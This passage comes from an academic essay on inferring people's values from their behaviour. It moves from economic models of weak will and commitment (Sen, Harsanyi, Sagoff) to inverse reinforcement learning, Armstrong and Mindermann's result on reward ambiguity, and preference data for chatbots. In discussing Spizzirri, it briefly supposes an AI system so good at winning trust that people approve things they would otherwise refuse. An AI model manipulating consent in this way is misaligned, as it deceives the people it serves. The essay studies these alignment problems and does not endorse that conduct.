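and the person tends to choose the option with the higher total. The weight w represents how much of her felt duty influences what she does. At full weight, w is 1. Now imagine two versions of Ana, neither of whom feels any duty to keep the wallet.

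| | First Ana | Second Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Desire to keep the wallet | 8 | 8 |
| Desire to return it | 2 | 2 |
| Felt duty to return it | 10 | 5 |
| Weight w | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total for keeping | 8 | 8 |
| Total for returning | 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 | 2 + 1 × 5 = 7 |
| Total for returning, with duty at full weight | 12 | 7 |

Both keep the wallet. But assume that a person judges she ought to do whatever has the highest total when duty has full weight. The first Ana then judges that she ought to return the wallet, by 12 to 8, and acts against her judgement. The second feels some duty to return it, but because 7 is less than 8, she doesn't judge that she ought to, all things considered, and she thinks she may keep it.

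People do not choose the option with the higher total every time. Under the logit rule, a standard way of allowing for this, the probability that either Ana keeps the wallet is

e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁷) = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73.

If each of them found a hundred wallets like this one, each would keep about 73, so watching them for longer would not help us tell them apart. Changing the amount of money inside would not help either, because both become more likely to return the wallet than to keep it once the desire to keep it falls below 7. The second Ana also begins to judge that she ought to return it at that point. The first Ana judges that she ought to return it whenever her desire to keep it is below 12, so between 7 and 12 she usually keeps it even though she thinks she ought not to.

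In this model, behaviour depends only on the product of weight and duty, and many pairs of numbers multiply to 5. A third woman might feel no duty but enjoy returning things, with desires of 8 and 7, and she would behave the same way. Computer scientists have since proved a more general result of this kind. The model also makes the observer's task easier by putting desire and duty on one scale, which Huemer thinks is impossible.

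### Telling the two apart

The easiest way to tell the two Anas apart is to ask whether they ought to return the wallet. We would expect the first to say yes and the second to say that, all things considered, she need not. This assumes that they understand the question in the same way and answer honestly. It also assumes that they have not changed their standards to excuse themselves, as Batson's participants did after assigning tasks unfairly, so it would be better to ask them before either finds a wallet.

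We could also look for guilt. The first Ana should feel guiltier, but the second may feel some guilt too, since Ross thought that people feel some compunction about breaking a duty even when something else outweighs it. An observer would therefore have to compare how guilty they feel, and assume that none of the guilt is left over from their upbringing.

A third test uses only choices. Suppose that before looking at the money, each Ana can pay her sister to take the wallet to its owner, and that at this calm moment she gives duty its full weight. The first Ana assigns a value of 12 to having the wallet returned for certain. If she doesn't send it with her sister, there is a 73% chance that she will keep it, which she now values at 8, and a 27% chance that she will return it. Not sending it is therefore worth 0.73 × 8 + 0.27 × 12, or about 9.1, so she would pay her sister up to 2.9 units.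 The second Ana assigns a value of 7 to a certain return and about 7.7 to not sending the wallet, so she would pay nothing.

People do sometimes risk money to protect themselves from temptation. In a study in the Philippines, the economists Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers a savings account whose balance they would forfeit unless they passed a nicotine test six months later, and 11% accepted. Someone who signs up probably thinks she ought to stop smoking, or at least wants to. A refusal is harder to interpret. Someone who refuses may be happy to smoke, confident that she can stop without help, or short of money. In Ana's case, the test assumes that she foresees the temptation and has no other reason to get rid of the wallet, such as fear of the police. It also assumes that her calm choice expresses her judgement better than her later one does, which the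 two choices alone cannot establish.

Finally, we could see what each Ana demands of other people. If a friend with the same desires found a wallet, the first Ana would tell him to return it and the second would not. This assumes that they hold others to their own standards. But anyone who might lose a wallet has a selfish reason to want finders to be honest, so a demand is better evidence when the person loses something by making it, such as a friendship.

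Any one of these assumptions could be false, but they would mostly fail for different reasons. If a woman says beforehand that keeping a lost wallet is wrong, pays her sister to remove the temptation and falls out with a friend over the same thing, it is hard to believe she sees nothing wrong with keeping one.

### Sen, Harsanyi and rankings of rankings

*Rational Fools* (1977), by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, is the best-known criticism of economists for using one preference ranking for too many purposes. They use it to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices. Sen argues that a person who had no use for these distinctions would be a fool.

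The argument rests on three kinds of motive listed in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005): narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. If hearing that somebody is being tortured makes you feel sick, and you try to stop it, you act from sympathy, and your own welfare improves if you succeed. If it does not make you feel worse, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you act from commitment. Commitment can lead people to choose an option they expect will leave them worse off.

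Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains, the second asks which one he would have taken. The first says the smaller one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since he got the apple he would have chosen. The reply works only if the first boy would have taken the small apple because he enjoys seeing others well fed. If he would have taken it because he thought it was the decent thing to do, he has lost something, even though he would have made the same choice.

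The Hungarian-American economist John Harsanyi had already used two rankings for each person in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, which he first published in 1955. Her subjective preferences are the ones she actually has, including any concern for other people. Her ethical preferences are those she has in the perhaps rare moments when she makes herself impartial. Harsanyi modelled impartiality by asking what she would prefer if she had an equal chance of being each person affected. Her ethical ranking then follows the average

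W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n,

where U₁ to Uₙ represent how well each of the n people's own preferences are satisfied.

Suppose Ana is equally likely to be the finder of a wallet or its owner. If the finder keeps the wallet, the outcome is worth 8 to the finder and 0 to the owner, an average of 4. If the finder returns it, the outcome is worth 2 to the finder and 9 to the owner, an average of 5.5. So Ana's ethical preference is to return the wallet, though her subjective preference may be to keep it.

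The ethical ranking does not always match what people call their moral judgement. If the owner is so rich that getting the wallet back is worth only 3 to him, the average for returning it is 2.5 and Ana should ethically prefer to keep it, though most people think he is still entitled to his wallet. In *Individual preferences and social justice*, De Vita argues more broadly that satisfying individual preferences is the wrong foundation for judgements about justice.

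Sen thought Harsanyi's two rankings were an improvement on one. But he objected, as the blog post *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains, that they give a person no basis for choosing when they conflict. He proposed ranking the rankings themselves. Suppose Ana can return the wallet with the money, return it without the money, or keep everything. Her moral ranking puts these options in that order and her selfish ranking reverses it. A third ranking puts returning the empty wallet first. Ana can think it best to act on the moral ranking, and better to act on the third than on the selfish one. A ranking of rankings can therefore describe someone who falls short of her own standard but still cares by how much, which no single ranking of the three options can do.

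An observer cannot learn from Ana's choices alone how she ranks these rankings, because if she is weak-willed, she may never act on the one she puts first. Sen thought economists exaggerated how hard it is to learn about people by talking to them.

### Sagoff's ski resort

Mark Sagoff, an American philosopher who writes about environmental policy, describes a discussion with his students in *The Economy of the Earth* (1988). Disney had planned to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. About six students said they had visited the valley or would visit it if it stayed undeveloped, but many more wanted to go if Disney built the resort. Sagoff then asked whether the government had been right to approve the plan, and almost all the students thought the plan was despicable.

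The students were being consistent, because whether to ski at a resort that already exists is a different question from whether anyone should build it. Lift tickets would therefore have been good evidence that the students liked skiing but very poor evidence of what they thought about the permit. Sagoff had given a similar example in *Economic Theory and Environmental Law* (1981), of someone who buys a holiday home while disapproving of the holiday-home industry because it destroys wilderness. He thought the situation largely determines which kind of preference a person expresses. In shops, people mostly pursue their own interests, but when they vote or answer a survey, they tend to say what they think is best for everyone.

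Some economists try to include both kinds of preference by putting a price on people's convictions. Three economists at the University of Wyoming showed people photographs of the American Southwest in clear and hazy air and asked how much they would pay to preserve the clearer view. Sagoff calls this a category mistake, because it treats a belief about what is right as a desire. He points out that supporters of teaching creationism in schools can raise a lot of money, but the amount people will pay measures how strongly they hold a belief, not whether there are good reasons for it.

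A price cannot show whether a conviction is correct, and it is an unreliable way to find out whether someone has one. Keat (1994), in *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment*, distinguishes valuing a clean river for the pleasure of looking at it from judging that it is wrong to pollute it. He thinks the first kind of value can be priced, but that pricing the second is a category mistake. A person who offers 50 dollars for the river might have either reason or both, and the 50 dollars combines them without showing how much each contributed.

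Voting is a kind of behaviour too, though votes may seem to be better evidence. One vote hardly ever decides the result, so a student gives up almost nothing by voting against the resort, whereas boycotting it would mean missing a skiing trip. Her vote is probably better evidence of what she thinks is right than of how much she would sacrifice for it. Keat also doubts that the conflict is between consumers and citizens. He suggests that people share two values, protecting nature and enjoying consumption, and have to decide between them as citizens.

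### When a person's choices conflict

Sometimes people's choices follow no consistent ranking. A diner may take cake when a cafeteria puts cake at the front of the counter, and fruit when it puts fruit there. Behavioural welfare economists try to work out what makes people better off when their choices break the weak axiom in this way.

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel 2008) proposes a cautious criterion. Roughly, x is better for a person than y (written xP*y) if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances. By this criterion, neither cake nor fruit is better than the other for the diner. If she never takes soup when she could have cake or fruit, both are better for her than soup. Bernheim and Rangel show that, under weak assumptions, this relation never forms a cycle, so any finite menu contains at least one option that no other option beats.

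Because the criterion never overrules a person's choices, it often gives no answer. If she picks the fruit 999 times and the cake once, it no longer ranks them. It also can't rank returning wallets against keeping them for the first Ana if she returns them when she is calm and keeps them when she has the money in her hand. The second Ana keeps them in both situations, so by this criterion keeping them is better for her. That is a conclusion about her welfare, and the owner might still think she ought to return the wallet.

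Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to leave out choices that people made by mistake. One of their examples is an American visitor to Britain who looks left and steps into traffic coming from the right. Nobody would infer that he wanted to be hit. Economists can identify errors like this from evidence about where people look and what they know, without assuming anything about their deeper preferences. But such evidence would not justify leaving out the first Ana's choice, because she knows what she is doing.

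Other economists go further and try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. On this view, the inner agent has consistent preferences, and the shell distorts them before the person acts. They argue that psychology doesn't support this picture. If a dish looks more tempting at the front, a diner with perfect memory and logic might still take whatever is there. She need not have made a mistake, and there may be no fact about whether she really prefers cake or fruit.

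This is a strong objection to claims about the diner's true preference, and it would also be a good one against an observer who assumed that everyone's true preferences give duty full weight. The first Ana is different because she has a judgement about what she ought to do and reproaches herself when she acts against it. We can look for evidence of that judgement without inventing an inner agent to hold it. But it does not follow that returning the wallet would be better for her, since it would cost her 200 dollars.

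### What economists can still use preferences for

Daniel Hausman, an American philosopher of economics, defends the use of a single ranking against Sen. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), he argues that preferences in economics are, or should be, total comparative evaluations, which compare options in every respect that matters to the person. Her liking for money, her sympathy and her sense of duty therefore all help to determine the ranking. On this view, a person can act from commitment and still have a single ranking, but because she can, that ranking need not measure how well off she is.

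Hausman denies that choices alone reveal how a person ranks the options, because choices also depend on beliefs. Shakespeare's Romeo drinks poison when he could have lived with Juliet, but only because he thinks she is dead. His choice does not reveal that he would rather die than be with her.

Weakness of will is a further difficulty. If the first Ana's choice must follow her total evaluation, then she ranks keeping the wallet highest in that evaluation, and her judgement that she ought to return it must be separate from it. If her choice can depart from her total evaluation, then even someone who knew all her beliefs could not infer the evaluation from what she does.

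Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists must mention beliefs but thinks they can do so only in describing the options. Romeo believed Juliet was dead, so his options should be described as death and life without her, rather than death and life with her. Economists can then still treat a preference as a pattern in his choices. The same method works for another of Sen's examples, in which a polite guest leaves the last apple in a bowl but takes one if there are two. He seems to break the weak axiom until we describe the first option as taking the last apple.

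This freedom to distinguish options needs a limit. If we could count every apple on every day as a different option, no behaviour would be inconsistent, and we could learn nothing from the weak axiom. An economist therefore needs some idea of which differences matter to the guest, and the guest's manners probably affect which ones do.

Another objection is that a pattern in someone's choices cannot explain those choices. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that a theory can explain by bringing many different cases under one pattern, without naming their causes. Economists often need only this kind of explanation. Suppose a town offers a reward that raises the desire to return a wallet from 2 to 4. The total for returning it rises to 9 for both Anas, and the probability that each keeps it falls from 0.73 to 0.27. An economist who had only watched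 them choose could predict this without knowing what either of them thinks is right.

But the town might put up posters reminding people of their duty. If these raise the weight the first Ana gives her duty from 0.5 to 0.7, her total for returning the wallet becomes 9, and she keeps it with probability 0.27. The second Ana already gives her duty full weight, so she still keeps the wallet with probability of about 0.73.

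## Inferring values from behaviour by algorithm

A machine designed to help Ana needs more information about her than an economist who only predicts her choices, because it has to decide whether to help her keep the wallet or return it. Stuart Russell and other computer scientists have suggested that artificial intelligence (AI) systems could learn what people value by watching what they do. The main method is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function gives each combination of situation and action a number, and researchers use it to represent what a person is trying to achieve.

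### From rewards to behaviour and back

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer describes a world as a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. For a driver, the states might be the positions and speeds of the cars on a road, and the actions might be steering, braking and accelerating. The programmer also chooses a reward function. A computer then searches for the policy, or rule for what to do in every state, that collects the most reward over time.

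Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy, such as the way a person drives, and searches for a reward function that would make that policy a good one. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Russell described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. There are a great many, including one that gives zero for everything, because then no policy is better than any other. Ng and Russell therefore preferred reward functions under which the observed policy does much better than the alternatives.

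Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. We can remove other ambiguities by watching the same person in more environments. A driver who always takes the coast road may like the view or be avoiding the motorway toll, and we can find out which if the toll is abolished.

People make mistakes, so researchers now usually assume noisy rationality. On this assumption, a person makes random errors, but makes a costly error less often than a cheap one:

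P(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a)).

Here P(a | s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s, and Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect if she does. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better action. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and if it is very large she almost always chooses the best action. The logit rule that gave both versions of Ana a 73% chance of keeping the wallet is this formula with β = 1 and a difference of 1 between the Q values of the two actions. But β = 0.1 and a difference of 10 also give 73%, so we can't tell from that probability alone whether Ana cares a little and chooses carefully or cares a lot and chooses carelessly.

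Random errors can make rewards easier to infer, because their frequency shows how close two options are in value. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied choosers of roughly this kind in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). They found that a person's behaviour in one environment is compatible with many reward functions, but that her behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can determine her rewards up to a constant. This is a strong result, but it assumes that we know how she gets from rewards to actions. If Ana is weak-willed, her errors are not random, because she makes them when she has the money in her hand.

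### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can infer without that knowledge. They use "planner" to mean whatever turns a person's reward function into a policy, including all her biases and mistakes. They assume the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so watching her longer could not help.

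Even then, every reward function is compatible with her behaviour, because any reward function, even one on which Ana most wants to burn wallets, can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces her actual policy. Similarly, any planner that could have produced her policy will do so under some reward function. Someone who assumes that Ana is perfectly rational will therefore always find rewards that fit, and nothing she does will show that the assumption was wrong.

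Suppose Ana lets her sister post the wallet to its owner when Ana is calm, but keeps the wallet when she is alone with the money. The table gives five explanations. In each pair of numbers, the first is the reward for returning the wallet and the second the reward for keeping it.

| Explanation | Rewards when calm | Rewards when alone with the money | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak will | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | Picks the higher reward when calm, but keeps the money when alone with it |
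| Indifference | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Produces this behaviour whatever the rewards are |
| Perfect success | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Always picks the higher reward |
| Perfect failure | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Always picks the lower reward |
| Weak will reversed | −0.6, −0.4 | −0.6, −0.4 | Picks the lower reward when calm, but keeps the money when alone with it |

Most people who knew Ana would say she was weak-willed. Armstrong and Mindermann call indifference, perfect success and perfect failure degenerate pairs, and they can construct all three for any policy. The "weak will reversed" explanation changes the sign of every reward and adjusts the planner so that the behaviour stays the same. On this explanation, Ana wanted the money all along, and her mistake was letting her sister post the wallet.

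A machine that used the first explanation might remind Ana to ring her sister, while one that used the reversed explanation might try to stop her.

Such a machine could try to play safe, but Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, whatever it does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible. Regret is the difference between the reward a policy earns and the most that any policy could have earned. For example, suppose the machine has to return a wallet or keep it, and one of these is worth 1 and the other −1. Choosing wrongly gives a regret of 2. If the machine tosses a coin, it earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1, half of the maximum.

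### Why simplicity does not help

Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually choose among them by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference does not rule out a planner that ignores rewards, even though positing one looks like cheating.

The complexity of a pair is measured here by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If a pair fits Ana's behaviour, applying its planner to its rewards reproduces that behaviour, so the pair cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of her behaviour alone. The degenerate pairs are barely longer than that description. For indifference, we add an instruction to do what it describes whatever the rewards are. For perfect success, we add an instruction to give a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and then to pick the action with the higher reward.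 For perfect failure, we also add some minus signs to the instructions for perfect success.

The weak-will explanation is probably longer, because a realistic version has to specify how much temptation affects Ana in every situation. Real biases are complicated, and a full account of somebody's planner would have to include their details. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

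Suppose the description of Ana's behaviour takes 1,000 bits, the indifference pair 1,010 and the weak-will pair 1,200. A standard way of favouring simplicity halves a theory's starting probability for each extra bit, so indifference starts out 2¹⁹⁰ times as probable as weak will. Both predict the same behaviour, so observing it cannot change those odds. The reversed pair differs in length from the weak-will pair by only a few bits, since a short instruction can change all the signs, and a few bits are a poor basis for deciding whether Ana is honest.

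The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the weak-will pair is written as "0" and everything else is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are more complex. NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, published its reviews in 2018. One reviewer said that an earlier version had not justified this conjecture, but was satisfied by the reply. The same reviewer thought that the result about regret added little to Everitt's. Another complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on people. These criticisms are fair, but they do not affect the reversed pair, which remains about as simple as the original however complex the original is.

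### Two gaps between behaviour and value

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of the is-ought problem. A person's behaviour is the "is" and their reward function is the "ought", and nobody can infer the reward function from the behaviour without further assumptions. But this description can blur two gaps, one between what a person does and what they value, and another between what they value and what is valuable.

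Hume's complaint applies to the gap between what Ana values and what is valuable. What she values is a fact about her, so inferring it from her behaviour is more like diagnosing a disease from a symptom that several diseases cause, and other facts can help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a very good hand, but Bob has been betting confidently, and she stays in. She may want to win his money and have worked out from the cards that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. Her choice fits both explanations. If we could inspect the procedure in her head, and knew which parts of it represented the cards, we might see that she stays in only when the cards favour her. That would be good evidence that she wants the money, but no such inspection could show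 whether she ought to want it.

Still, their comparison with Hume is partly right, because facts alone do not always settle which of a person's motives express her values. Suppose we knew everything that went on in Ana's mind when she kept the wallet, including her guilt afterwards. We would still have to decide whether her attraction to the money was one of her values or an influence that led her away from them. Armstrong and Mindermann call an assumption that settles such questions a normative assumption, and they think observation alone can never supply one. Ana's own judgement is a good reason to call her choice a mistake, but giving it more authority than her behaviour is itself a normative assumption.

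Even a perfect account of what somebody values would not show what they think they ought to do. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, imagine a shopper who values a trinket at 60 dollars. It costs 30, and the penalty for being caught shoplifting is 100. Buying the trinket is worth 30 to him, and stealing it is worth 60 minus 100 times the probability of being caught. If that probability is below 30%, he steals it. A program that observed him could infer his values exactly, and would then learn to shoplift.

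### Duties as rewards, constraints or biases

Suppose Ben has returned every wallet he has found, none containing more than 200 dollars, although he would have liked the money. An observer could treat his honesty as a reward and say returning a wallet is worth 500 dollars to him. She could treat it as a constraint and say he pursues money only in ways his rule permits. Or she could treat it as a bias and say he cares only about money but hands wallets in out of childhood habit. All three fit what Ben has done, but they lead to different predictions.

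| | Reward | Constraint | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben finds 10,000 dollars | Keeps it | Returns it | Returns it if the habit is strong enough |
| Ben can pay 50 dollars to learn where somebody has lost a wallet | Pays, so that he can return it | Does not pay | Does not pay |
| A machine finds 200 dollars on Ben's behalf | Should return it | Should return it | Should keep it for him |

The observer could avoid the odd prediction about paying to find wallets by using a penalty for keeping them instead of a reward for returning them. If she made the penalty enormous, she would also predict that Ben returns the 10,000 dollars. But she would then have to predict that he would pay almost anything to avoid a tiny risk of keeping somebody's wallet by accident, and few honest people would do that.

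Arnold and colleagues favour treating norms as constraints on a machine's choices. The machine would first find the actions that best satisfy its norms, then choose whichever of those has the highest reward. In one of their examples, a program moves around a small grid towards one of two goals. The nearer goal has a high reward but is forbidden, so the program learns to go to the other.

They also point out that many norms depend on the past. Whether Ana may spend the 200 dollars in her pocket depends on how she got it. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, simulated a robot that should give a patient care if and only if the patient's most recent signal was one of consent. The patient gave or withdrew consent only occasionally, and the state recorded each signal only when it occurred. The researchers demonstrated the correct behaviour and used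 inverse reinforcement learning to copy it. In each of 500 trials, the resulting program did the wrong thing between 30% and 70% of the time. It could not do much better, because a reward function defined on these states leads to the same action whenever the state is the same, and the state usually did not include the patient's most recent signal.

Adding that answer to the state would fix the problem. Kasenberg and colleagues agree that this would work here, but object that designers would have to know in advance which parts of the past matter, which they consider almost the same as already knowing the norm. That is a good point about learning unfamiliar norms, but the robot failed because of how the researchers described its situation, not because rewards cannot represent duties. Kasenberg and colleagues' own method searches for a rule in formal logic that explains the behaviour. They say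 it could find the consent rule in principle, but expect it to take a long time.

A program that found the right rule could still apply it badly. For example, a robot that followed the consent rule to the letter might let go of a patient who said "stop" while it was lifting him out of bed. In *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, Arnold and Scheutz argue that earlier work on machine ethics had not considered this kind of problem.

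Some researchers who treat values as rewards now use a separate reward for each value. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) does this and represents a person's value system by the weights she gives to the different values. An observer can then see which value an action serves, which a single number would hide. The method was tested on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's. But because it adds up the weighted rewards, enough of one value can always make up for the loss of another. It would therefore treat Ben's honesty as something he would give up for enough of another value. The method is also meant for agents who act mainly on their values. If Ana values honesty but often gives in to temptation, it will probably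 underestimate how much she values it.

### Putting the mistakes into the model

One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is to tell the computer which mistakes people tend to make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) did this for false beliefs and temptation. It modelled temptation by assuming that people multiply the value of a reward by 1/(1 + kd), where d is the delay and k measures how impatient they are.

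Suppose k is 1, a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10 to a woman, and a donut is worth 6. The café is five minutes away, and she will pass a donut shop after three. When she sets out, the meal is worth 10/6, or about 1.7, and the donut is worth 6/4, or 1.5, so she heads for the café. When she reaches the donut shop, the donut is worth 6, but the meal, still two minutes away, is worth only 10/3, or about 3.3, so she eats the donut. If she had foreseen this, she might have taken a longer route to avoid the shop.

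Evans and colleagues' program infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. In one test, a person went to the donut shop twice and the café once, and the program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A version that allowed only for random errors inferred that she preferred donuts.

The researchers also asked 120 people to explain routes like these, after showing them two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. When the walker stopped at the donut shop on the way, participants rated highest the explanations in which she had given in to temptation. When she took the long way round, they preferred explanations in which she was avoiding temptation.

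This makes the program's assumptions look natural but does not show that they are correct. The program's hypotheses did not include the reversed pairs, so it could not infer one. It was also built to treat the value each meal would have without any delay as what the walker really prefers, although some people may simply want to eat soon. The participants seem to have made the same normative assumption. Most of us would make it too, but nobody learned it by watching where people choose to eat.

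Another reply is to learn the biases from data. One approach, which Armstrong and Mindermann thought promising, starts with a planner close to noisy rationality and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. Another learns the planner from tasks whose rewards the researchers already know. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues reported that learning the planner led to better inferences than assuming the wrong bias, but that it required a flexible planner whose inaccuracy outweighed this benefit.

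Both versions also need information that behaviour does not contain. Learning from tasks with known rewards requires somebody to know what the person wanted in those tasks. Starting near noisy rationality requires assuming that people usually come fairly close to getting what they want. This mild assumption rules out perfect failure, but it works badly for people who fail most of the time. If someone smokes every day but wishes she could stop, a program built to treat her as roughly rational will probably infer that she wants to smoke.

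### Borrowing assumptions from language

People constantly interpret one another and often agree about who has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. People express these assumptions in much of their writing, including the many accounts of temptation, regret and relief in novels, diaries and advice columns. A language model trained on such text could therefore supply the assumptions to a program that observes behaviour. For example, the model might estimate the probability that somebody who keeps a wallet and then lies awake thinks she did wrong. Such estimates should be enough to make the degenerate pairs very improbable.

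The program would then take its assumptions from the people who wrote the text, and they do not always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Some writers would call guilt like Ana's a sign of what a person values, and others a leftover from childhood. A language model can output both opinions, but someone still has to decide which one the program should use.

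### Inferring values from other values

Even if a machine interpreted all of Ana's behaviour correctly, there would be many things she cares about that she has never had a chance to show. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) says he is confident that the French president's cousin does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never met the man. He infers this from things that nearly everyone values, such as health.

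He proposes that machines make the same kind of inference. An outcome's value to someone is what it is worth to her in itself, plus the difference she expects it to make to other things she values. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and she thinks a vaccination would reduce her risk from 10% to 4%. If she doesn't value being vaccinated for its own sake, it is worth 0.06 × 100, or 6, to her. A program that treated the vaccination itself as the reward would predict that she would want it even if she were already immune. If the program instead represented her reason for wanting it, it would predict that she would refuse in that case, and could also infer that she would welcome other protection against the flu.

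This method is useful for extending what we already know about somebody's values to new situations, but we cannot use it to check whether we started with the right ones. If we reverse the sign of everything Miriam values for its own sake, the method reverses the sign of everything else as well, and the result is just as coherent. De Font-Reaulx treats the ambiguity of behaviour as a separate problem, and thinks prior information about people's values and beliefs can help with it. He takes values to be psychological facts, so his method is not meant to show what is valuable. He leaves open whether a machine should help someone to smoke if they want to only because they wrongly think it is harmless.

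### The specification trap

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues more broadly against giving an AI system any fixed representation of human values, whether from inverse reinforcement learning or from written principles. He combines three problems. Facts about behaviour do not establish what ought to be done. Values such as liberty and equality cannot all be measured on one scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued. And AI systems change the world in ways that change what our concepts mean. For example, a system may learn to respect "consent" when the word means only explicit approval, and later become so good at winning people's trust that they approve of things they would otherwise have refused.

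He argues that a solution to one problem tends to rely on something that another problem rules out. A designer might respond to Berlin by keeping several separate goals, but she must still choose one action, and she cannot work out from facts about behaviour how to weigh the goals. If she collects more data about what people choose, the concepts she uses to interpret it may already be out of date.

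Spizzirri's use of the is-ought gap conflates the two gaps that Armstrong and Mindermann's comparison can blur. He points out that someone who prefers one answer to another may be expressing a deep commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding, and says that more behavioural data cannot show which, because what people choose and what they ought to choose are logically distinct. They are distinct, but whether a person misunderstood the question is a fact about her, and we can often find it out by asking. His use of Berlin also proves less than it may seem to, because people too have to act when their values conflict, and nobody concludes from this that they have no values to act on.

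Spizzirri admits that he has proved only that the known solutions interfere with one another, not that a fixed representation could never work. He thinks a system falls into the trap when its representation stops changing in response to the people it affects, so he recommends systems whose values continue to develop. This would clearly help with a concept like consent. But the changes will be improvements only if people can tell the system that it has misunderstood them. If Ana says, "I kept the wallet, but I shouldn't have", a system that treats her remark as more behaviour has to explain it with another planner and reward function, and it can do so without concluding that she meant what she said.

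## What preference and moral-judgement data measure

Developers of AI systems can ask people to compare options instead of inferring their values from what they do. For a chatbot, developers often show people two answers to the same request and record the choice. Computer scientists call such records preference data, even when the choices concern right and wrong. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, use the term "moral preferences" but note that these could also be called judgements about which action to take. What people were thinking about when they chose matters more than the name.

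### How a choice between answers becomes a score

Suppose Ana asks a chatbot whether she may keep the wallet. Answer a tells her kindly that anyone would be tempted and that she probably needs the money. Answer b tells her to return it. Raters read both and choose one. A program then gives each answer a score r, and assumes that

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which has the same form as the logit rule. The program adjusts the scores until they make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It learns to predict scores from the text, so it can also score answers that nobody has rated. The developer can then train the chatbot to give answers with high scores.

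Only differences between scores matter, because adding 5 to every score leaves all the probabilities the same. A high score therefore means that people would choose an answer over the alternatives, which may all be bad.

The formula also leaves out the question the raters were answering. Suppose 50 raters choose the answer they would enjoy receiving, and 80% of them choose a. Another 50 choose the answer that gives better moral advice, and 30% of them choose a. Overall, 55 of the 100 choose a, so the program scores a about 0.2 higher than b. It would have scored a about 1.4 higher than b using only the first group, and about 0.8 lower using only the second. A chatbot trained on the combined score would lean towards comforting Ana, although most of the raters who considered what she ought to do preferred the other answer. Some raters may be answering yet another question, such as which answer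 the developer wants them to choose. Hiring more raters of the same kinds would only make the estimate of 0.2 more precise.

### Asking about facts and asking about rules

A developer could try to avoid this by asking people only about facts and letting a computer apply the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether that method gives the same results as asking people to apply the rule themselves. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in a block of flats, and guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features. For example, a dog broke the rule if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking.

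For each rule, the researchers selected 2,000 photographs or comments and gave each batch of them to different people, 3,373 in all. For each batch, twenty people in a "descriptive" group said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if a person reported at least one feature. Twenty people in a "normative" group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then said which features it had.

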